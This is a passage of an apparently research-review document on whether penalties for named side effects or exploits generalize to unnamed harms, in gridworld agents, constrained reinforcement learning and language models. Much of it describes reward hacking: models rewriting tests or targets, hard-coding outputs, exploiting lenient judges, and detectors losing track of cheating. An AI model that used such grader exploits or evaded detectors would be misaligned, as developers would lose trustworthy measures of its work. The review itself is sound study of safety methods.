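Counting changed cells fails near generators because it treats every change as harm, including changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty on what the agent can no longer do. For every possible state of the environment, they ask how easily the agent could reach it now, and how easily it could have reached it from a baseline state in which the agent did less. The penalty is the average loss:

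d = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) is between 0 and 1, and it is larger the more quickly the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a room has three vases and a floor, each either intact or damaged. That makes 16 states, and with everything intact the robot can reach all of them. Once it breaks a vase, it can reach only the eight states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises it to 0.75. Scratching the floor also halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty generalizes to floors by construction, even though nobody listed floors as a hazard. However, it penalizes a scratch as much as a broken vase unless the designer adds weights.

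The agent's behavior depends heavily on the penalty's baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since that would have happened without the agent.

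Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in the two tests, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. The penalized agents that failed scored 0, so the penalty had caused the harm, as it had with the yellow patterns in SafeLife.

The 2018 paper's solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and to count the action's later consequences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described a case where this fails. An agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with having done nothing from the start. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but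 the 2018 agents returned the vase to the belt under that same comparison.

### A penalty that survives full optimization

The 2020 paper also has the clearest evidence in this group against a simple version of the hypothesis. Its agents earn a bonus for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the environment. In effect, this penalizes losing options. The agents act in small grid worlds with vases to avoid and boxes that can get stuck in corners.

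| World | Side effects per run, no bonus | With the exact bonus | With a learned estimate of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Not feasible | 1.04 |

Krakovna and colleagues confirmed with a separate calculation that every agent with an exact bonus reached the optimal policy for its reward. The agents caused no side effects, even though no stronger search was possible in these worlds. As the theory suggests, even the strongest search does not get around a penalty that leaves the agent nothing to exploit.

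The grid worlds are very small, however, and the exact bonus takes every possible state into account, which becomes impractical even with three boxes. The learned estimate, which would be needed in any realistic environment, let some side effects through. In the worlds with coins, agents with the exact bonus trained for a million runs and the others for 100,000, which may explain part of the difference. But in the vase and box worlds both kinds of agent trained for 50,000 runs, so the estimate probably accounts for much of the harm. The experimenters did not continue training against the learned estimate to see whether agents would find more of its errors.

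### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied a related idea to SafeLife, whose boards have billions of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue some other goal. With one such auxiliary goal, the reward for taking action a in state s is

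R(s, a) − λ·|Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

where Q is the total future reward the agent could expect on the auxiliary goal. The absolute value means that gaining ability costs as much as losing it, which discourages the agent from acquiring power as well as from breaking things.

The auxiliary goal needs no connection to safety. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q for this reward, then trained on the combined reward for 3.9 million more. The penalty had no term for green cells, so damage to them was an entirely unlisted hazard in this experiment.

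The control was an agent trained for the same total number of steps on the task reward alone.

| Boards | Side effects, compared with the control | Task reward, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near generators | 39% | 111% |

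This counts as generalization under the fair test, because unlisted harm decreased on all four types of board and the agents gave up no reward on three of them. The simpler penalty on changed cells prevented damage at least as well on the boards without generators, but near generators it left agents wandering around and usually earning no reward.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the method works because destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. The same kind of shared cause lets a robot protect the floor by slowing down near vases. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, although this explanation implies that more goals should help, as they had in earlier, smaller worlds. Turner and colleagues offer no firm explanation for this result.

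The experimenters changed the penalty weight, the number of auxiliary goals, the size of the compressed description and the number of different training boards, all on the easiest task, but they did not vary optimization strength. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training boards, although even the worst version of the method caused fewer side effects than the control. At high penalty weights, the agents stopped moving. The learning curves show results over time, but the penalty weight rose a hundredfold over the same period, so the curves do not separate the effect of more training from that of a heavier penalty.

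Stronger optimization might change the outcome. Wainwright and Eckersley had found that penalties almost always reduced performance, and Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones. Their agents sometimes earned more than the control, perhaps because the penalty happened to guide learning. A perfect optimizer could not benefit this way, because a penalty cannot raise the maximum task reward. It would have to give up reward to protect green cells wherever the two conflict, and would gain from any damage that Q failed to register. Q was also fixed during the final phase, like a reward model that is never updated. An experiment with larger networks and several lengths of training at a constant penalty weight could show whether the benefit lasts.

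### Caution that carries over to new tasks

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a separate safety agent in SafeLife only to avoid side effects. A second agent then learned the task, with a penalty for choosing actions that differed from those the safety agent would have chosen. Without further training, a safety agent trained to avoid damage while removing patterns on still boards could guide an agent that was creating patterns near generators. Overall, the results were about as good as with a penalty designed for the task. They were better on removal boards with generators, because the agent trained with that penalty caused little damage but failed to complete its task.

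This transfer is across tasks, and the hazard stays the same. The safety agent learned from SafeLife's own measure of side effects, so damage to the board was already a listed hazard. The experiment included no unpenalized agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much harm one would have done on the same boards. The same setup could test whether caution extends to unlisted hazards if the safety agent's training left out one kind of damage, such as damage to oscillating patterns.

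## Experiments: constrained agents and learned cost functions

SafeLife set the weight of each penalty by hand, and agents under the heaviest penalties stopped doing their tasks. Constrained reinforcement learning instead lets the training algorithm adjust the weight until the agent meets a cost limit. Some experiments with this method run far longer than SafeLife's, but most measure only the costs they constrain, so they provide more evidence about listed hazards than unlisted ones.

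### How the multiplier works

The most common method, known as Lagrangian, combines the reward R(π), the listed cost C(π) and the limit d in one objective:

R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. In each round, the agent first acts under its current policy while the algorithm records its reward and cost. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the objective. Finally, it updates the multiplier:

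λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is under it, but it never goes below zero.

*KFCPO* (2025) describes agents that gained reward quickly early in training but exceeded the limit for long periods because the penalty multiplier adapted slowly. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that multiplier methods tend to oscillate and are very sensitive to their settings. They instead give the agent a small bonus for staying under the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty as the cost passes the limit.

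The hypothesis is harder to test when the multiplier changes during training, because the penalty then varies along with the amount of training. SafeLife's gradually rising penalties caused the same problem.

### Three routes

Suppose the cleaning robot can take three routes through an office, and the limit on broken vases is zero. Route A earns 10 points and breaks one vase. Detour B earns 6 points and harms nothing. Shortcut C earns 9 points and breaks no vases, but it scratches the floor, which the limit does not cover.

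| Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice if the robot knows A and B | Choice if it knows all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 | A | A |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 9 | A | A |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 9 | A | C |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 9 | B | C |
| 100 | −90 | 6 | 9 | B | C |

The multiplier starts at zero and rises by 0.5 each time the robot breaks a vase. A robot that knows only A and B switches to B once the multiplier passes 4. It then breaks no vases and scratches no floors, so it looks cautious. A robot that has found C switches to C once the multiplier passes 1. Its listed cost is then zero, so the multiplier stops rising. Even raising the multiplier to 100 would not make it switch to B, because neither B nor C has a listed cost and C is worth 3 points more than B at every multiplier.

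The first robot's apparent caution counts as generalization only if route A, which an unpenalized robot would take, also scratches the floor. In that case, the penalty has reduced a harm it doesn't list. Otherwise, it has prevented only broken vases.

A robot that discovers C late in training switches from B to C immediately. The listed cost stays at zero, and the designer sees only that the reward has risen from 6 to 9, which looks like an improvement. If the limit is above zero, the multiplier provides another clue. Suppose the designer tolerates one broken vase in every four trips. A robot that knows only A and B can take A on a quarter of its trips, and the multiplier settles near 4, where the two routes score the same. After the robot finds C, the multiplier falls to about 1. A sudden drop in the multiplier therefore suggests that the agent has found a way to meet the limit while giving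 up less reward. The new way may be harmless, but the designer should check it.

### A cost that covers every exploit

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that look clean to a sensor, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Two hand-written policies were checked on 20 random layouts. The one that hid all the dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward, while the one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and 3.6.

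An agent trained only on the proxy hid two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty for each of two exploits, hiding dirt and still holding dirt when the episode ends. This agent hid none and delivered two of the four units. Both agents had a final proxy score of 23.

The cost in this experiment equals the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds 1 to the proxy. If the robot delivers it, the unit also adds 1 to the true reward. If the robot hides it or never delivers it, the unit adds 1 to the cost instead. Over a whole episode, therefore,

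proxy gain = true reward + cost

and subtracting λ times the cost from both sides gives

proxy gain − λ·cost = true reward + (1 − λ)·cost

The penalized objective equals the true reward when λ = 1, and the true reward minus the cost when λ = 2, the value Osei used. The penalty covers every harm, and the agent cannot gain over whole episodes by circumventing it. The experiment therefore shows what a complete penalty can achieve, but not whether an agent would also avoid harms that the penalty leaves out.

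Even for listed exploits, the evidence is limited. Osei used a single layout and knew both exploits before writing the cost. The multiplier stayed fixed at 2, and no cost limit was enforced during training. Demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch and may have mattered as much as the penalty. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back toward that of the unpenalized agent. Osei does not report results for an agent trained with demonstrations but without the penalty, so the two effects cannot be separated.

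The penalized agent also didn't give up both exploits. According to the paper, it never abandoned dirt, but its final run had a cost of 1 with no dirt hidden, so it must have ended the episode holding a unit. It may have run out of time, or the cause may be that the algorithm discounts each later step by 5%. Picking up dirt earns 1 point at once, and a 2-point penalty that arrives 14 or more steps later is worth less than 1 point. An agent that discounts the future can therefore gain from an exploit that loses points over the whole episode.

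The experimenter could turn this into a test of unlisted harm by removing undelivered dirt from the cost and checking whether the agent stops hiding dirt but holds on to it instead. The robot carries only one unit at a time, so it could keep at most one of the four units.

*MC-CPO* (2026) tests a constraint with a changing multiplier on a simulated tutoring system that can raise engagement through a known exploit. Without the constraint, the system used the exploit almost all the time and earned a return of 0.999. With the constraint, it almost never used the exploit and earned 0.600, the theoretical return for the safe policy. This matches the robot that knows only routes A and B, since training did not find a profitable shortcut like C, if the environment contained one.

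### Minimizing an estimated cost

The robot in the three-route example knows what each route costs. Real agents often rely on a critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from an action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, show why an agent that tries to minimize this estimate will tend to see costs as too low. (The lead author is not the Gao of the reward-model experiments.)

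Suppose an agent compares 10 actions, each with a true cost of 20, using a critic whose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 10 estimates averages 12.3. With 100 actions, the lowest averages 7.5. If the limit is 10, at least one of the 100 actions will usually appear safe, although all are equally unsafe. This is regressional Goodhart applied to cost, and the underestimate grows as the agent compares more actions.

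Gao, Ding and colleagues tested two established constrained methods by comparing the critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training in several environments. Their own method stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and raises the estimated cost of similar states. In runs of 10 million steps, the estimates moved close to the true costs and violations fell. Adding a constant to every estimate worked less well than this targeted increase, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3.

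These errors concern listed hazards. The simulator still records every collision, so the designer can see the listed cost rise, and new data can correct the critic. No signal records scratches on the floor, so new data cannot correct how the agent treats them. The stored memories might also lead the agent to avoid unlisted hazards that resemble listed ones, but the experiments did not measure this.

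### Learning the cost from feedback

A cost model trained on people's judgments, like the one in Safe RLHF, might cover harms that the designer never listed. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives this as a reason for learning costs, since a self-driving car can behave unsafely in too many ways to list.

In this method, an evaluator sees a stretch of behavior and labels it unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The model gives every moment the label of its stretch, then treats a moment as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. It can therefore mistake a harmless moment that often precedes a crash for an unsafe one. An unsafe moment never appears in a stretch labeled safe, so with enough correct labels, the model's only errors are to treat safe moments as unsafe. An agent that keeps the learned cost within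 the limit then also keeps the true cost within it.

This guarantee requires labels for every situation, but a policy reaches new situations as it improves. Chirra and colleagues note that the model is prone to errors in those situations, so they ask for labels whenever a run contains enough unfamiliar states. This method used about 1,950 queries and worked better than other methods of choosing runs, which had a budget of 2,000.

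They also froze a cost model learned with one simulated robot and used it to train a four-legged robot from scratch. In one task, the new robot violated the constraint 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained on the true cost. In the other, its average cost was 37.3 against a limit of 40, while the robot trained on the true cost averaged 40.9. The robot trained on the learned model earned somewhat less reward in both tasks. The learned model therefore also constrained a different robot, but the hazards were the same.

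*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) finds the opposite error in models that learn from comparisons, which can underestimate the average cost. Comparisons show which of two runs was worse, but not how much worse, and one collision can lead to many more. Suppose nine runs each cost 10 and a tenth costs 200, for an average of 29. A model that gives the tenth run a cost of 30 still ranks all the runs correctly, but its average is only 12. If the limit is 20, an unsafe policy would be classified as safe.

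Li and colleagues reduced this error by pushing the estimated cost of unsafe runs further above the limit. The next table shows the true costs of agents trained with different cost signals on three navigation tasks. "Labeled stretches" refers to the method of Chirra and colleagues, as Li and colleagues ran it.

| Task | Limit | Known cost | Comparisons, standard model | Comparisons, adjusted model | Labeled stretches |
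|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The agents trained with the standard model kept their learned cost within the limit, but their true cost exceeded it by 20% to 35%. The excess was undetectable from their training data, which did not include the true cost. This is closer to circumvention than the critic's errors are, since the cost measured in training stays low while real harm continues. The agent that used the labeled stretches had the opposite problem, earning a return of 5.8 in the Goal task, compared with 23.5 for the agent with the known cost.

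That low return may be due more to the labels than to the method. When Chirra and colleagues labeled every moment separately on a Goal task with a limit of 40, their agent earned a return of 24.7, close to the 26.2 of the best agent with known costs.

An experiment by Li and colleagues comes nearest to showing that agents exploit errors in a learned cost model. They trained one agent against a frozen model and another against a model that they kept updating with new labels. In the Goal task, the first agent had a higher true cost (22.7 versus 18.5) and earned slightly more reward. We would expect this if the policy had moved toward behavior whose cost the frozen model underestimates, but the model may have been too lenient from the start. The comparison does not vary the length of training, and longer runs against the same frozen model could separate these explanations.

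Neither study tests whether a learned cost covers harms that nobody specified. Chirra and colleagues generated their labels with a script that used the simulator's true cost, and Li and colleagues assumed noise-free feedback. A human evaluator might mark a scratched floor as unsafe without being asked to watch for it, but the script could flag only hazards already included in the true cost.

### Longer training and missing hazards

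A short training run may end before the agent finds a shortcut. The 10-million-step runs by Gao, Ding and colleagues contain about 10,000 full-length episodes. If an agent comes across shortcut C once in 100,000 episodes on average, it has a 9.5% chance of finding it in such a run and an over 99% chance in a run of 500 million steps.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for that long. It compared seven safety methods with an unconstrained agent on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually in ten runs each. The basic multiplier method kept the listed cost below the limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and in all 16 at the harder levels, though it rarely earned the highest reward among the safe methods. The unconstrained agent stayed below the limit in only three of the 24. Long training therefore did not generally break the constraint on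 listed hazards. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), extending one run by 125% improved both reward and compliance.

These results do not distinguish generalization from circumvention, because the listed cost is low in both cases. An equal number of steps also does not mean equal optimization. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit on how much each update can change the policy, the rewards for three of the methods on one task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

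Other experiments change the test conditions but still include the hazards in the cost function. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on layouts and target speeds they have not seen before, but the agents still receive a cost signal for each collision and can learn from it. In *CRAX*, "safety transfer" means starting from an unconstrained policy and then adding the constraint, without introducing a new kind of hazard. In one robot-arm task, all but one of the methods tested this way exceeded the limit, which suggests that habits learned without a constraint can be hard to remove.

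Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, observe that current methods are hard to adapt when the cost function changes, and propose a way to retrain quickly. Faster retraining would help once a designer has added scratched floors to the list of penalized hazards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that results from constrained learning apply only to the hazards tested.

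A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that combines unusually long training with hazards that the cost function omits. One of the tasks in *CRAX* could be used for this. The agent pushes a block to a goal and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards without any cost. An experimenter could treat the block as a fragile parcel and count how often it crosses a hazard, with and without the constraint, at several lengths of training. The agent has to stay close to the block to push it, so keeping itself away from hazards might keep the block out of them too. With more training, the agent might learn to push the block across a hazard and walk around the hazard itself. The test would need modest compute, since the benchmark's full evaluation of hundreds of runs takes two weeks on a single graphics processor.

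## Experiments: language models penalized for named exploits

A language model has many more ways around a penalty than a robot with three routes. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks scored by an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests on code or a second language model that judges answers. Graders make mistakes, so a model can sometimes earn full marks without doing the task, for example by rewriting the test. In most of the experiments below, the trainer names one or more of these exploits, adds a detector for them and subtracts points whenever the detector finds one. The named exploits are the listed hazards, and all other exploits are unlisted.

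### When an exploit still pays

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each task, often eight. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. A penalty therefore only has to push an exploit's reward below its group's average to make the exploit less likely, even if the exploit still earns some reward.

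*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to test whether models cheat. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and asked to make 57, one model changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another rewrote the test so that any answer would pass. The experimenters kept the original puzzle, so they could always compute the true reward.

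An honest solution earned 1 point, a failed attempt earned 0, and a detected exploit earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even under the largest penalty, a detected exploit scored higher than a failed attempt.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the model writes eight answers to an easy puzzle: four honest solutions, two exploits and two failures. The average reward is 0.625, so an exploit worth 0.5 is below average and training discourages it. On a hard puzzle, the eight answers might be two exploits and six failures. The average is then 0.125, and training reinforces the same exploit despite the penalty. In general, if h is the share of honest solutions in the group and x the share of exploits, the exploit falls below average when

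h/(1 − x) > 1 − p

The left side is the success rate among answers that don't cheat. It has to exceed 75% for p = 0.25, 50% for p = 0.5 and 25% for p = 0.75. On a puzzle the model never solves honestly, none of the three penalties discourages cheating.

Khalifa and colleagues applied the penalties to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that cheated on 96% of puzzles when trained without a penalty. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better, which is consistent with the inequality. The model kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to the prompt not to modify the test, in a milder and a stricter wording. This suppressed cheating even faster, but honest solutions fell to about 40% with the milder wording and to zero with the stricter one.

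### New tasks and a new exploit

The experimenters then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from the harder LeetCodeDataset. They showed each model up to three of the tests for a problem and hid the rest. They used a second language model to look for solutions that copied the answers from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to pass.

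After training without a penalty, 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval cheated in this way. The share fell to 15% as the penalty increased. On LeetCodeDataset, it fell from 14% to 3%.

In training, the penalty covered tampering with files. The programming problems were new tasks, and the detector checked for hard-coded answers, an exploit that no penalty had covered. Unlisted harm was lower than in the unpenalized control, so the result counts as generalization. It is probably the clearest example among the language-model experiments.

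Before any of this training, the model hard-coded only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions. Unpenalized training raised that to 38%, and the largest penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase. The penalty may have taught the model to be careful, or it may have kept the model from learning to see graders as something to fool, so that less bad behavior spread to the new tasks. To distinguish these explanations, one could start with a model that already hard-codes many answers and check whether a penalty on file tampering reduces hard-coding below its starting level.

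The model also had no way to circumvent the penalty during training. In the puzzle environment, passing the test without solving the puzzle requires an improper file edit, and comparing the files catches every such edit. The penalty therefore covered every exploit available during training, as Osei's did in the cleaning gridworld, and further optimization could not have found an unlisted exploit that earned reward. The model encountered hard-coding only after training had ended, so the experiment never created the conditions under which the hypothesis predicts the penalty will fail.

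There are smaller reasons for caution. Khalifa and colleagues report this transfer for a single model and only at the end of training. The detector's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial. The rates count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so they would also fall if the penalized model passed more tests honestly. But that alone would explain the change on HumanEval only if passing solutions had become two and a half times as common.

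### Training for longer

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed penalized models for up to 360 training steps. They trained Qwen3-8B to write programs that pass a few tests, which the model could read but not change. Its main exploits were hard-coding the expected outputs and treating the example inputs as special cases. A passing program earned 1 point, minus λ times a detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the model had cheated.

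The researchers compared two detectors. HackTrace reads the activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it writes the code. The "self-report" detector shows the model the finished code, asks whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the activations at that point. The researchers trained both on programs labeled as cheating or honest.

Without a penalty, more than 80% of the passing programs cheated. The next table shows this share under each detector at three penalty weights, measured on problems the model had not trained on.

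| Penalty weight λ | Training steps | Cheating with HackTrace | Cheating with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20–120 | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 140–240 | 94.8% | 40.9% |
| 1 | 20–120 | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 1 | 140–240 | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 260–360 | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 20–120 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 140–240 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 260–360 | 0.0% | 5.0% |

At λ = 1, longer training ended cheating under one detector and left it at about half of passing programs under the other. At λ = 0.5, the order of the two detectors reversed, and longer training made the HackTrace models worse. So the same detector and extra training led to opposite results at different penalty weights.

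The rewards partly explain this. At λ = 0.5, HackTrace gave cheating programs an average score of 0.88, so a program that cheated and passed still earned 0.56 points, while a failing program earned about −0.08. Some training problems had a deliberately wrong visible test that no honest program could pass, so cheating still earned the most on those problems. At λ = 1, the reward for cheating fell to about 0.11 with HackTrace, but only to 0.33 with the self-report detector, which gave cheating programs lower scores.

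This doesn't explain the results at λ = 0.5. HackTrace penalized cheating more heavily there too, yet its models cheated more. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. Chance may have played a part, since they continued only five to eight runs for most of the later entries in the table. The 95% interval for the 50.9% figure extends from 17.5% to 83.8%, which suggests that individual runs ended very differently.

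The zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the problems used for measurement had correct visible tests, which an honest program could always pass. A model that had stopped cheating on these might still have cheated on the problems with a wrong test, where an honest program earned no reward.

With the self-report detector, heavy penalties had a different side effect, a rise in empty files. In runs at λ = 10 without the wrong tests, cheating stayed close to zero under both detectors. But with the self-report detector, the share of attempts that ended in an empty file rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360. With HackTrace, it was between 17% and 26%. The self-report detector had begun to flag honest programs, and late in the first 120 steps the penalty on those that passed averaged about 2 points. A passing program earns only 1 point, so writing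 an honest one now lost points on average.

The model became inactive in these runs, as the SafeLife agents did under heavy penalties, but here the cause was a detector that couldn't tell good behavior from bad. Refitting the same kind of detector on more complete labels largely fixed the problem. Over steps 260 to 360, 26% of attempts were honest passes, compared with 6% before.

The random seed alone can also determine the outcome. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Jiang and colleagues trained ten models with a self-report penalty and ten without, changing only the seed within each group. Seven of the unpenalized models learned to pass the one visible test while failing the hidden ones. Two of the penalized models did the same, one solved nothing, and the other seven did mostly honest work. An experiment with only one penalized model could therefore have produced any of these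 three outcomes.

The Qwen3-8B runs also had a KL penalty, which in the reward-model experiments had much the same effect as stopping training early. In these runs, the penalty's weight mattered little. When it was reduced a thousandfold, cheating stayed above 80% without a detector and below 5% with HackTrace at λ = 10.

### Exploits the detector has not seen

A penalty based on a learned detector, like one based on a learned cost model, might cover exploits that nobody named. Jiang and colleagues tested whether learned detectors can catch such exploits, but did not train a model with the detectors as a penalty. They fitted several versions of the HackTrace detector on examples in which the model could edit the tests and nearly all cheating was done that way, then applied them to programs with hard-coded answers.

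Before the training examples included hard-coding, the weakest version of the detector scored a cheating program above an honest one for the same problem 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best version did so 96% of the time. The two differed only in how they combined evidence from different parts of the model's output. Once the training examples included hard-coding, every version exceeded 99%. Some detectors therefore cover an unlisted exploit, but a designer can't assume that a given detector will.

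Detection also depends on how cheating is defined. When the examples labeled only successful exploits as cheating, most detectors ranked failed attempts to tamper with the tests as less suspicious than honest work. A penalty based on such a detector would not discourage failed attempts, so a model could keep trying.

A detector that recognizes cheating at first may also stop recognizing it as the model changes. In one set of runs, the penalty depended only on the program's surface text. It lost its effect as training continued, and cheating returned. The exploits were still on the list, but the detector no longer recognized them. This failure counts separately from circumvention through unlisted harm when evaluating the hypothesis, although the designer sees a low measured penalty and a high reward in both cases.

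### Adding penalties as exploits appear

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks for which no program can check the answer. The team trained one model to write replies to patients in counseling and another to write short stories. The reward came from a model of human preferences. Their method, Dynalize, uses a separate language model to look for exploits during training instead of naming them in advance.

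Every five training steps, this language model reads 32 recent answers and identifies which ones the reward model scored highly. If it finds a suspicious pattern in several of them, it adds a description of the pattern to the list of penalties. A smaller model then checks each new answer against the list and subtracts half a point for every match. A penalty is removed once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

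The next table compares this method with training on the reward model alone. The benchmarks are independent tests of counseling and writing quality, which stand in for the true reward.

| Task | Training | Reward model's score near the end | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | Evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
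| Stories | Reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | Evolving penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, training on the reward model alone produced the familiar pattern in which true quality rose and then fell. The evolving penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline by more than half, but did not eliminate it. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counseling benchmark, which could have favored this method, but two other graders confirmed the advantage.

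How habits changed before they were penalized is better evidence about generalization. Under the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In the run with evolving penalties, the share grew in the same way, apparently while other penalties were already active, and declined only after a penalty explicitly covering the habit was added. The earlier penalties had no visible effect on this habit, so caution did not generalize to it. This is only one habit, and it is harmless in any single reply, but the comparison includes an unpenalized control, which many experiments lack.

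The benchmark scores are tentatively more encouraging. Compared with using the reward model alone, adding the penalties helped most on the part of the counseling benchmark that rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, raising the score by 1.14 points. Many of the penalties targeted this directly. Clinical accuracy rose by 0.19 points. The penalties seem to help less with qualities further from the listed habits, though some penalties also concerned content, so clinical accuracy was not entirely outside the list.

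Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons, each between a good answer with none of the habits found in the first run and an answer with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A model trained against the new version still overoptimized it, with benchmark scores rising and then falling while the reward kept increasing. The new exploits were mostly different from the first set.

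The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts this. Two runs might find different exploits by chance. But when the experimenters trained a model on longer conversations against the original reward model, it developed some of the same habits as before, such as asking several questions at once. That is partial evidence against chance, so the retraining probably contributed to the new exploits.

Updating the list worked better than training on the retrained reward model alone. But the main experiments didn't include a run with a fixed list of penalties, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from updating it. The method also can't penalize a habit until it appears in several answers. That delay is acceptable for an overused word, but not for a habit that does serious damage in a single occurrence.

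### Blocking one exploit

A more direct test is to block a single exploit and see what replaces it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran this test on a small model trained on mathematics, with another language model judging its answers. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, but some also accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

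In four runs, the experimenters added a rule that rejected one of these patterns, so the model could never earn any reward from it. In all four, the model went on to exploit a different pattern. This is what circumvention looks like when an unlisted exploit earns as much reward as the listed one did.

A second exploit took hold within the 300 training steps in only two of the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. This suggests that the first exploit usually crowds out others, and that blocking it makes room for another. If so, the block made the unlisted exploit more likely.

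However, the experimenters had made such replacements easier by first teaching the model all 14 exploits under study. A model trained on 14 exploits will find a substitute more easily than one trained on a single exploit. They taught the exploits by replacing about a quarter of the examples in an earlier round of training, because only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled before training matched any of the 14. In three control runs without this preparation, no exploit took hold.

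### Which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict the first exploit before training began. A pattern can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. They call the result the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

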